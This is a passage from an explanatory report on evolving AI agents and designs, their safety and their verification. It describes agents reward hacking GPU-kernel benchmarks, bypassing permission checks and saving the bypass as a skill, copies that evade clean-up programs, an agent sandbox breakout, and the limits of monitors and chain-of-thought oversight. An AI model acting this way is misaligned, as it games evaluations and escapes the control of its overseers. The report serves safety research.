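| Agent | Programming contests | Machine learning competitions | Research code | Weather model | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,536 | 0.678 | 15.0% | 0.262 | 55% |
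| Step 47 | 1,713 | 0.730 | 19.7% | 0.798 | 39% |
| Step 85 | 1,790 | 0.722 | 19.9% | 0.793 | 32% |
| Human-designed | 1,511 | 0.708 | 19.6% | 0.404 | 39% |

Every agent in a given column used the same language model, so the gains came from the harness alone. In a separate test on programming contests with a larger budget, the small model Gemini 3 Flash scored 1,858 with the step-85 harness, while the much stronger Claude Fable 5 scored 1,796 with the starting harness. A safety test of a model can therefore become outdated when someone evolves a better harness for it, even if the model itself hasn't changed.

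### Did evolution make the agents more honest?

In the reward hacking test, each agent tried to speed up GPU kernels that it could time only in isolation. Srikanth and colleagues then measured the kernels' speed again inside programs that train neural networks, using 38 combinations of kernel and program. Kernel tasks had played no part in selecting the agents.

A kernel counted as a case of reward hacking if it was more than 2% faster in isolation but then either lost more than half of that gain in real training or crashed. For example, a kernel that was 40% faster in isolation but only 10% faster in training would count.

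The rates fell from 55% (21 of 38 cases) to 39% (15 cases) and then 32% (12 cases) along the line of descent. The human-designed agent's rate was also 39%. If the cases were independent, the drop from 21 to 12 would be borderline statistically significant. The difference between 12 and the human-designed agent's 15 could easily be chance. The cases aren't fully independent, and the rates come from one lineage, so another run of the search might produce agents that hack more.

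The result shows that selecting for performance doesn't have to make reward hacking worse. Srikanth and colleagues call the drop in hacking emergent because the grade never measured hacking. But the grade rewarded solutions that still worked on private data, and a kernel that is fast only in the visible test fails in much the same way as a solution that works only on public data. Separating the two scores may therefore have caused the drop, although no run used a single score for comparison.

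One evolved change was an instruction reminding the model that its solutions would face a hidden test and that it should prefer approaches that generalise. This instruction might also explain the drop, but nobody has tested the agent without it. Another change looked in the code like a safeguard against lucky high scores, but when Srikanth and colleagues replayed it on the test runs, it had never affected which solution the agent chose.

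The definition also includes kernels that are slow in real programs because of an honest mistake rather than cheating. An agent that never sped up a kernel would have a rate of zero. A lower rate could therefore mean better engineering, fewer attempts at risky changes or less exploitation of the test.

The evolved agent from step 85 repaired the private scoring script for one task, which had crashed on all its test cases whenever one failed. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the system fixed the fault rather than exploiting it. This is encouraging, but the fix could also raise the agent's grade, since one failure no longer meant losing the whole score. A rule that compares only grades would just as readily accept a harmful change to a scoring script if it raised the grade. Separate scores help only if the agent can't alter the private one, and they don't correct a private score that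 rewards the wrong thing. In that case both loops would move towards the wrong target, as in Lo and Zhao's model.

AIDE² was also less recursive than the study's title suggests. In the main run, the human-designed agent, using Claude Opus 4.7, wrote all the changes, and the evolved agents were only the code it edited. Srikanth and colleagues later let the step-47 agent do the editing in three runs of 50 steps. The final grades averaged 0.780, compared with 0.782 with the human-designed agent. The step-47 agent's runs came close to their final grades after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the others, so the evolved agent may find improvements faster. But Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive because each agent had only three runs.

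### When safety wears away

A search can weaken an agent's safety even if nobody rewards unsafe behaviour. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) use "misevolution" to mean self-improvement that leads to unwanted or harmful results. They found it in agents built on some of the best models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. In some cases, the agents behaved less safely as they accumulated memories. In others, they introduced security holes when they made or reused tools.

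Gong and colleagues describe how this can happen. Suppose two coding agents both discover that they can finish a task by bypassing a permission check. One finishes the task and keeps no record of the method. The other saves the method as a reusable skill and gets a high score for the task. It then uses the skill in later tasks where nobody would have allowed it, and a model trained on its work may learn the same shortcut.

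The saved skill may also leave out the conditions that made the method acceptable. For example, bypassing a check can be harmless on a test computer, but a note that reads only "if permission is denied, use this command" doesn't restrict the command to test computers.

An evolving agent may lose a safeguard even when selection doesn't favor losing it. Suppose each accepted change has a 2% chance of breaking a safeguard that no test covers. The safeguard then has a 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, chance of surviving 50 changes. Adding a safety test that catches nine out of ten such changes before the system accepts them lowers the risk per change to 0.2% and raises the chance of survival to about 90%. This is why Gong and colleagues recommend making security checks a condition for accepting a change, so that a high task score can't compensate for a violation.

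They describe six forms that the problem can take, and one change can cause several of them:

- An agent's priorities drift, for instance from reliable findings to publishable ones.
- Later changes build on earlier mistakes and enlarge them.
- False or harmful information gets into the agent's memory.
- A safeguard weakens while performance on tasks improves.
- The evaluator changes, or a fixed evaluator keeps favouring the wrong candidates.
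- Descendants or other agents pick up an unsafe habit.

The evidence for these risks is uneven. Gong and colleagues caution that many of the studies they cite show a single failure, such as a model that behaves differently when it seems to be under observation, and not a failure that grows over successive versions. If five descendants of an agent share a fault, they may not have inherited it, because the fault may come from the language model they all use. To tell whether it was inherited, researchers would have to trace which memories or pieces of code each descendant received and test descendants without them.

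Shao and colleagues' experiments are stronger evidence on this point because the changes in behaviour followed the agents' own adaptation. They show that misevolution can occur in capable agents, but not how common it is in systems people use. Adaptation does not always weaken safety, since reward hacking fell in AIDE².

### Could AI evolve without us?

All these systems depend on people or fixed programs to run the search. *Evolvable AI*, published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026, discusses what might happen if that changed. It distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people decide what counts as success and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment without such control. The paper is by Viktor Müller, who studies the evolution of viruses, Luc Steels, an AI researcher, and Eörs Szathmáry, a theoretical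 biologist known for his work on major transitions in evolution.

The argument starts from the conditions for natural selection. When things copy themselves and the copies inherit differences that affect how many further copies they leave, the types that leave more copies become more common. This applies to programs as well as bacteria. In Tierra, a simulation in which small programs copied themselves and competed for computer memory and processing time, parasites evolved without anyone designing them.

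Müller and colleagues add that imperfect control favors agents that escape it, as antibiotics favor resistant bacteria. In an example with invented numbers, each copy of an AI agent makes three new copies per week and then shuts down. A clean-up program deletes 99% of ordinary copies but only 50% of a rare type that hides better.

| Type | Survivors per copy each week | At the start | After 4 weeks | After 20 weeks |
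|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3 × 0.01 = 0.03 | 1,000,000 | about 1 | 0 |
| Hidden | 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 | 10 | about 50 | about 33,000 |

The clean-up removes almost everything at first and seems to have worked, but nearly all the survivors are of the type it can't stop. Müller and colleagues conclude that control has to be complete, which is stricter than necessary in this example. If the program deleted 70% of the hidden type, each copy would leave only 0.9 survivors on average, and the type would die out. Control can be imperfect as long as each copy of every type leaves fewer than one survivor on average. But a new type may appear that hides even better.

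The paper's third premise concerns breeding. According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an article from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, people have bred animals for traits such as milk yield that don't affect whether people can control them. But developers select AI for cognitive ability, which could also help it deceive people and evade control. AI could be dangerous without being more intelligent than people. The rabies virus, for example, manipulates the behaviour of mammals even though it has no intelligence. AI could also evolve faster than organisms because it can pass on what it has learned and design its changes instead of waiting for random mutations.

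### Domesticated or feral?

The philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks this overstates how close the danger is. In July 2026, the same journal published his letter *Domesticated, not feral*, which condenses a longer essay. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry accepts that AI undergoes selection, but argues that the result depends on who does the selecting. Dogs also evolved, and people generally trust them more than wolves. Companies, customers and regulators mostly want helpful, obedient AI, so those traits spread.

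Boudry's view builds on *The Selfish Machine*, a 2025 paper with Simon Friederich. Its argument, as summarised in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), is that evolution becomes less Darwinian the more that intelligent agents plan and direct it. Boudry and Friederich agree with their opponents that AI that reproduced without human supervision could be a grave danger, but they dispute that this is about to happen.

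Müller and colleagues present the Darwin Gödel Machine as a sign that AI research is "edging closer" to an ecosystem scenario, because the system improves its own ability to produce new versions. But Boudry points out that people chose the benchmarks, that the agents' reproduction depends largely on their scores, and that none of them copy themselves outside the experiment. He is right about this system, where an agent can be excellent at editing its own code and still leave no descendants if the outer program doesn't pick it.

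But human control of reproduction doesn't guarantee that people get what they want. Boudry argues in a later essay that a deployed language model gains nothing from deceiving anyone, since its future copies don't depend on doing so. An agent in an evolutionary search can gain from deception, because a higher score leads to more descendants. An agent that misleads the evaluator can therefore spread under full human control, without any wish to deceive. Boudry's standard for Darwinian deception is that deceptive agents outcompete honest ones over many generations and pass the trait on. Ofria's digital organisms came close to this when they evolved to replicate slowly only during the test.

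However, those organisms were already competing to replicate, and the test was a barrier that some of them got past. This is good evidence that imperfect control can select for evasion once programs replicate on their own, but it is little help in predicting whether current AI agents will start replicating.

### What would settle the dispute?

Boudry disagrees with Müller and colleagues about whether more capable AI is harder to control. His main example is chess programs, which far surpass the best human players but don't resist human control. The comparison is weak because a chess program can only choose moves, while a coding agent can edit files and run commands. A better test would select many lineages of agents only for performance and regularly measure whether they stop when told to and stay within their permissions. The results would support Müller and colleagues if the agents became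 harder to control as performance rose, especially if this didn't happen in lineages selected at random. They would support Boudry if control stayed the same or improved. Reward hacking fell in AIDE², which slightly supports his view.

They also disagree about what happens when many people select AI for different purposes. Müller and colleagues argue that the easy copying of open models resembles ecology more than farming, and that some users will select for evading filters or attacking computers. Boudry replies that this is still breeding, as when thousands of farmers developed different crops, and that varied goals make it less likely that all AI will become selfish in the same way. On either view, users who deliberately breed dangerous agents could do serious harm. An agent that kept spreading after its users stopped choosing it would be evidence for Müller and colleagues' view.

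In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions and broke into other computers to do so. They acknowledge that this is not yet the result of evolution. For natural selection to occur, the copies would also have to differ in ways that they pass on and that affect which copies survive. Finding several generations of such copies on computers that nobody had assigned to them, with later generations harder to remove, would be strong evidence for an ecosystem scenario. If escaped copies repeatedly died out without human help, that would support Boudry.

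In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a sandbox and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. A reader commenting on Boudry's later essay describes the agents' behaviour as functional self-preservation and replication. The incident is a serious containment failure, and it weakens any assurance that domesticated agents stay where people put them. It doesn't show evolution, which would require successive copies with inherited differences.

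Boudry also expects less damage if AI does go feral. He compares it to computer viruses, which defenders have held in check for decades, and notes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. These comparisons are only partly reassuring, because known viruses don't redesign themselves using a language model, and a parasite can do enormous damage without destroying its host species. Boudry also thinks feral AI would be very hard to eradicate and that people would need obedient AI to hunt it down.

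### Controlling replication

Müller and colleagues want AI reproduction to remain under central human control that is "absolute and complete". Their reply adds that people won't understand the inner workings of complex AI and will have to judge it by its behaviour, but such tests can miss rare catastrophic failures. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, concedes that this is probably true and carries some risk, but notes that dog breeders managed for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. However, a breeder can usually tolerate one bad dog in a thousand, while one AI agent in a thousand that copies itself without limit could do far more harm.

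They also disagree about how much caution the uncertainty justifies. Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay protection against serious or irreversible harm. Boudry objects that the principle tends to leave out the benefits people give up. For example, several countries suspended the AstraZeneca COVID vaccine because of blood clots, although COVID caused far more clots than the vaccine did.

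This matters less for replication than for AI in general. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, so both sides favour the most important restriction. Agents would lose little usefulness under such a ban, because they can write code or answer questions without being able to copy themselves. Enforcing it would be harder, because anyone can copy an open model and build a new harness for it. Central control would therefore have to cover the computers that run the agents as well as the companies that release the models.

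Regulators would also need to know which systems to restrict. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that the distinction between breeders and ecosystems has little practical use without measurable limits. They propose an "evolvability risk assessment" that examines the whole system around a model, including whether it allows replication, inheritance and selection. One possible measure is the average number of unauthorised copies that each copy leaves behind despite attempts to remove them. The population grows if this number is above one. The agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine would score zero because they multiply only when the outer program picks them, but this measure would not show whether they cheat on their benchmark.

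## How can a design be checked when nobody understands it?

People often have to decide whether to use an evolved design before anyone can explain how it works. They can test it, prove that it has certain properties, limit what the search can produce, or examine the finished design to find its mechanism.

### What 10,000 clean tests establish

Suppose a design passes all 10,000 of a set of independent tests. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is about 5% when p is 0.03%. The tests therefore give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.03%. At that rate, a design used a million times a day could still fail 300 times a day. If a design passes all of a large number n of tests, the upper limit on its failure rate is roughly 3/n, so showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million tests.

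The limit holds only for conditions like those in the tests. Thompson's circuit could have passed any number of tests at 31 °C and still failed at a different temperature. The limit also doesn't apply to inputs that someone picks to cause a failure.

The tests must also have played no part in choosing the design. Suppose a search tries 1,000 designs, each of which fails 0.05% of the time. Each has a 0.7% chance of passing 10,000 tests without a failure, so about seven will, and the search will return one of those. Its record suggests a failure rate below 0.03%, but the true rate is 0.05%. Another 10,000 new tests would almost certainly reveal the error, because the design would fail five of them on average.

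New tests remove the effect of luck, but people who misunderstood the goal the first time may repeat the mistake in the new ones. This is one reason Lo and Zhao call for independent evaluation of AI systems that improve themselves. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) calls testing crucial for critical systems but notes that it can't provide formal guarantees.

### Proving that a circuit is right

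Testing every pair of inputs to a 32-bit multiplier would take centuries, but a proof can cover them all. *Arisca* (Li, Li and Xu, 2026) describes a program that uses algebra to produce such a proof. It treats every signal as a variable that is either 0 or 1, and every logic gate as a formula. For inputs x and y, AND is xy, OR is x + y − xy, and XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1, is x + y − 2xy.

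A half adder, which adds two bits a and b, shows how the method works. It outputs a sum bit s = a XOR b and a carry bit c = a AND b, which counts double. The circuit is correct if 2c + s always equals a + b, so the program starts with the difference between the two:

> 2c + s − (a + b)

It then replaces each output with the formula for its gate:

> 2ab + (a + b − 2ab) − (a + b) = 0

The result is zero whatever a and b are, so the half adder is always correct. If the designer had used OR for the sum bit by mistake, the result would be ab, which equals 1 when both inputs are 1 because the circuit would calculate 1 + 1 as 3.

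For a multiplier, the program starts with a formula, the output minus the product of the two inputs, and works backwards through the gates. The formula can grow enormously before its terms cancel. Many of the terms are always zero, because a half adder's sum and carry bits are never both 1, so any term that multiplies them together can be removed. The program finds the adders inside the circuit to remove these terms early.

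Li and colleagues tested four programs on 310 different 64-bit multipliers, with a limit of 10,000 seconds for each. They then repeated the test after two standard optimisation procedures, resyn3 and dc2, had rearranged the gates. The table shows how many multipliers each program could verify.

| Program | Original circuits | After resyn3 | After dc2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arisca | 310 | 277 | 222 |
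| DynPhaseOrderOpt | 299 | 272 | 222 |
| RevSCA | 245 | 216 | 170 |
| AMulet | 243 | 23 | 7 |

The optimised circuits still multiply correctly, but their adders are harder to recognise. A program can verify a circuit that nobody understands, but such programs work best when the circuit has familiar parts. An evolved multiplier without familiar parts might be correct but too hard to verify this way.

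The proof also covers only the list of gates, so it would not have helped with Thompson's circuit, whose timing depended on something not in any logic diagram.

### What is a network supposed to compute?

Trained networks, unlike multipliers, usually have no exact definition to satisfy. According to *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026), ordinary programs often have natural requirements, such as eventually stopping, but it may be unclear what "correct" means for a network. For example, nobody has a formula for which arrangements of pixels show a cat, and if one existed, it could be used instead of the network.

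People can write down some of what they want, but the formal version may mean something else. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies on checking the plans of AI agents, found that automatic translations of ordinary language into formal rules usually have the right form but often the wrong meaning. For example, "don't destroy customer records" might become "never use the delete command". An agent could obey that rule and still overwrite every record with blanks. A proof that the agent follows the rule would be valid but wouldn't protect the records.

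Formal verification can catch errors that tests miss, but it can't catch a gap in the specification. If the specification requires only that the output be in order, the sorting program that always returned an empty list would provably meet it, just as it passed its tests.

Mathematical proofs can avoid some of this difficulty because they follow exact rules. Lo and Zhao describe OpenAI's September 2026 announcement that about 10,000 AI agents had proposed a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The agents took about 88 hours to find it and 17 more to formalise and verify it in Lean, a program that checks proofs. Lean can confirm that each step follows from the previous ones even if nobody understands the whole argument. People still have to check that the formal statement matches the intended problem.

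### What can verifiers prove about networks?

Researchers have mostly studied a narrower property called local robustness. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) defines it for a single example x₀ that belongs to a known class. The network must give the correct class for every input x that satisfies

> ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε

Under the most common distance measure, this means no pixel changes by more than ε. A proof covers all of these altered images at once, rather than one at a time as testing does.

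Suppose a network has one input x and two hidden neurons, its output is y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x), and someone wants to prove that y stays below 1.5 when x is between −1 and 1. Each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so a verifier that adds up these ranges can show only that y is at most 2. It can then split the problem into two cases. When x is positive or zero, the second neuron outputs 0, and when x is negative, the first one does. In both cases y is at most 1, which proves that it stays below 1.5.

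The best verifiers calculate much tighter bounds than this, but they also split problems into cases. Each split can double the number of cases, so 50 splits could produce about 10¹⁵ cases.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how these methods performed on the 3,373 problems in the main track. The problems came in 24 sets, up from 16 in the previous round, described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 problems, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

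Some of these networks have requirements that people care about. For instance, one set checks ten properties of networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each of these networks has only five inputs and 300 neurons.

The people who propose the problems aim for ones that verifiers have some chance of solving, so the 94% success rate is less impressive than it sounds. The largest network has 138 million weights, but some of its problems allow changes to only a single pixel. The two image-classifying transformers in the competition have 68,000 to 76,000 weights. Their designers made them unusually small and replaced one standard component to make verification easier. A language model with a billion weights is more than 13,000 times as large as either transformer.

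Even for small networks, provable robustness involves a tradeoff. The table shows results for four of the six networks in another set, all trained to make proofs easier. For each network, the winning tool had up to 1,000 seconds per image for 10,000 images.

| Images and largest change per pixel | Network | Correct | Correct and proved robust | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
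| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

Ordinary networks can classify about 97% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, so these networks lost a lot of accuracy. The wide network in the second row was more accurate than the standard one, but the verifier proved robustness on fewer images. The wide network might still be just as robust, because the verifier ran out of time on more than twice as many images.

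*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concluded that current methods could not give strong assurances about the behaviour of the most advanced AI systems. The 2026 results don't change that, because the competition's networks are much smaller than those systems and its properties are much narrower.

### Who checks the verifier?

Verifiers can also be wrong. Eight of the competition's 13 tools gave at least one answer that was incorrect or lacked the required counterexample. The winner gave one such answer, and the fourth-place tool gave 94. To discourage mistakes, the competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one. It also includes networks built to have known answers, because a false proof can otherwise go unnoticed when no other tool finds a counterexample.

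Vibecheck, the second-place tool, had no recorded mistakes. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent. This means people may soon rely on verifiers whose code they understand little better than the networks those verifiers check.

A verifier could instead produce a proof that a smaller, simpler program can check. This is difficult for large networks, because verifiers often replace them with simplified versions. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) proposes splitting the proof into two parts, one showing that the simplified network has the required property and the other showing that the simplification is valid for the original. Ladner and colleagues say the competition may eventually require checkable proofs.

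People can also check a system while it runs. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes this as the most mature approach for agents and the only one with demonstrated use in production. However, these checks guarantee safety over only one or a few steps. In one study it describes, blocking most individually unsafe actions did not reliably lead to safely completed tasks. For example, a monitor might let an agent withdraw money from one account but block the deposit into another, leaving the money missing.

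### Limiting the search in advance

Designs are easier to check if people restrict the search before it starts, for example to code that they can read. In *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems*, Tom Beyer of Google Cloud (2026) says AlphaEvolve returns "human-readable, optimized code". Readers can see whether such code deletes files or connects to another computer. For a neural network, though, the code describes only the architecture. A line that multiplies an input by a matrix is easy to understand, but the matrix may contain millions of trained weights that do not appear in the code.

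Another option is to allow only building blocks that verifiers can handle. Some researchers already redesign networks to make them easier to verify. One database system in the competition originally used several networks and a switch that chose between them. Verifiers had trouble with the switch, so the researchers trained a single larger network instead.

How a network is written also affects how hard it is to verify. Relusplitter, a tool used to create another set of problems, rewrites networks to make them harder to verify without changing the functions they compute. A search could try to do the opposite by giving higher scores to designs that a verifier can check quickly. This would work only for properties that people can specify, and any restriction may exclude good designs.

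Varying the test conditions during the search also helps, as Thompson proposed for his circuits, but it prevents a design from depending on a condition only if the tests vary that condition. If every test uses the same kind of camera, a classifier can still depend on a quirk of that camera.

### Making safety part of the score

A search can also select for safety as a second goal. Researchers have done this mostly for adversarial attacks, in which someone changes an image slightly to make a network misclassify it. Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço (2026), in *NERO-Net*, evolved image classifiers using the score

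> F = (1 + β²) × C × A / (C + β² × A)

C is the share of ordinary images that the network classifies correctly, and A is the share of those images that it still classifies correctly after an attack. The constant β sets how much C counts. With β = 1, a network with C = 0.9 and A = 0.1 scores 0.18, while one with C = 0.6 and A = 0.4 scores 0.48. C and A average 0.5 for each network, so the formula favours networks that do reasonably well on both measures.

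During the search, Valentim and colleagues used an attack that changes every pixel once, by a small fixed amount, in the direction that increases the network's loss. They expected a stronger attack, which takes many steps, to bring nearly every candidate's score close to zero, leaving evolution with no partial successes to select.

The best network classified 87% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly and 33% of them under attack. Longer training raised these figures to 93% and 47%. The network had trained only on ordinary images, so its architecture probably explains some of its resistance to attack. But it needed training on attacked images to reach about 40% against AutoAttack, a set of four stronger attacks. Architecture alone may offer little protection against such attacks.

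The safety score also had a loophole. In early experiments, some networks gave the same answer for almost every image. With ten equally common classes, such a network is right 10% of the time, and an attack hardly ever changes its answer. With C = 0.1 and A = 1, it scores 0.18, the same as the network above that classifies 90% of ordinary images correctly. Valentim and colleagues closed the loophole by penalising any network that gave one answer more than 90% of the time.

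Other searches measure robustness differently. According to *HERCULES* (2026), REASON uses a score that doesn't depend on any particular attack, and WsrNAS considers a wide range of attack strengths. *HERCULES* also mentions a shared benchmark that gives the ordinary and robust accuracy of networks trained to resist attacks, which should make these searches easier to compare.

Robustness to small changes suits this approach because software can measure it automatically for every candidate. It is much harder to measure whether an AI agent will misuse its permissions in a situation nobody has thought of. Including robustness in the search's score does not make designs safer in these harder-to-measure ways.

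### What does a saved seed make repeatable?

Good records let people investigate a search after it has finished. Saving the random seed makes the random choices repeatable, but the search is guaranteed to return the same winner only if every candidate also gets the same score as before.

The scores may differ slightly, because computers round numbers and may add them in a different order each time. Training can amplify these differences, and a small change in score can decide which of two similar designs survives. Ladner and colleagues faced a related problem when checking counterexamples that were barely valid, so they kept the software versions and type of processor the same so that these cases would give the same result each time.

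Searches that use language models are harder to repeat. Safdar and Saadeldin kept a log of every experiment and the code for every accepted change, but they don't claim that another run would produce the same experiments, because the language model's responses vary. They expect only the general pattern of early gains and a later plateau to recur. People can still rebuild the accepted networks from the saved code.

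If a search with seed 42 produces a network with a strange extra connection, running it again with the same seed will reproduce the connection without revealing what it does. Researchers can learn more by keeping the seed fixed and changing one part of the search, such as the evaluator, to see whether the connection still appears. They can also try other seeds, because a connection that evolves in 19 of 20 runs is more likely to be useful than one that evolves only once.

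A record of each design's ancestors can show when a feature first appeared and how it changed the score. Thompson and Layzell, for example, found the first ancestor of the tone circuit that responded to frequency and compared it with its parent. But later mutations can give a feature a new role, so its origin may not explain what it does now. An agent's written reason for a change can also be misleading, because the change may have worked for a different reason.

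### Do interpretability tools work on unfamiliar architectures?

Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a trained network. One common tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to detect a particular property from the network's activations, the numbers its neurons produce. Another is the logit lens, which passes a language model's intermediate state through its final layer to show which words the model would predict from that state. Researchers also look for circuits, small parts of a network that account for a particular behaviour.

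Some of these tools depend on the architecture more than others. Every network has activations, so researchers can at least try a probe on any design. The logit lens works on standard transformers because each layer adds to a running total that keeps the same form, so it may fail on a design whose layers pass on information in different forms. Linear attention could also be harder to study than ordinary attention, because it merges earlier tokens into one memory instead of attending to each one separately.

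*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) combines circuit discovery with network verification to provide guarantees about the circuits it finds. Verification also depends on the network's architecture. Verifiers can in principle give exact answers for networks made from straight-line pieces, such as neurons that replace negative numbers with zero, but they often use approximate bounds to save time.

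### Models that reason without text

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives people a chance to spot problems. Some newer designs skip the text and feed a list of numbers back into the model. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that such models "naturally limit our visibility into their thought processes", even if nobody has trained them to hide anything.

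A search could favour designs that reason without text, even if nobody intends it to. Such reasoning takes fewer steps, so a search that rewards speed would score these designs higher.

Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, tested how much less effective monitoring is when a language model reasons in numbers instead of text. They compared versions of a model with one billion weights that reasoned in each way. They gave each version questions with and without a hint, such as "I think the answer is 1020". The monitor had to detect when the hint had changed the model's answer, but it saw only the run with the hint.

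The hints were always correct. A wrong hint would have made the task too easy, because a model that repeats an unusual wrong answer has almost certainly copied it. Ferreira and colleagues had to train the models to use hints. Before this training, one model that reasoned in numbers solved 56% of maths problems without a hint and 31% with one. Afterwards, it solved 54% without a hint and about 95% with one.

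Overall, a probe that read the activations at the model's answer was the most reliable monitor, whether or not the model reasoned in text. Monitors that read the text did equally well on maths problems, where the reasoning could contradict the answer. For example, the written calculation might give 70 while the model answers 60, the number suggested by the hint. Text was less useful for common-sense questions, where many arguments can support the same answer.

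Ferreira and colleagues also translated the numerical reasoning back into text, using the logit lens or a specially trained decoder. A monitor trained on these translations matched the best monitors on maths but not on common-sense questions. On new datasets, monitoring still worked well for maths but got worse for common-sense questions. They conclude that the type of task and access to the model's activations matter more than whether the model reasons in text.

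This makes the warning less alarming, but the experiment's conditions made monitoring easier. The models were small and based on transformers, and the probe learned from labelled examples of the behaviour it had to detect. People would have no such examples for a kind of misbehaviour they had never seen. Outsiders who can use a model only through a website can't read its activations, so they would lose more than its developers would if the text disappeared.

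### Are hand-designed networks any easier to understand?

People struggle to understand hand-designed networks as well as evolved ones. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* describes neural networks as "black-box models with a rather opaque structure". An engineer can explain why a transformer has each of its layers but not what each of its billions of weights does. In most architecture searches, gradient descent sets the weights, just as it does in a hand-designed network. How the architecture was chosen may therefore make little difference to how well people understand the network.

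The method that sets the weights may matter more, and evolution isn't always the worse method. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) compares two networks that generate the same picture of a skull. One came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors evolved images by choosing the ones they liked, and the other learned the picture by gradient descent. The network trained by gradient descent had a disorganised internal structure, which the evolved one largely lacked. A well-organised network might, for example, use one shared part to make both sides of a face symmetrical, while a disorganised one might handle each side separately.

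This is evidence against the idea that evolved networks must be harder to understand, but it comes from a very simple task. Picbreeder's visitors also made their selections without a fixed score, which most of the searches described so far use. Their choices may have produced the cleaner structure, and if so, an evolutionary search for accuracy might not produce it.

The argument that the search method matters little is strongest for designs such as AmoebaNet, which rearrange well-known layers, and weaker when a search introduces a new kind of memory or removes readable reasoning. Researchers have also spent years studying transformers, and what they learn from one model often helps with others that share its architecture. If every company used a search to produce its own unusual architecture, less of that knowledge would carry over.
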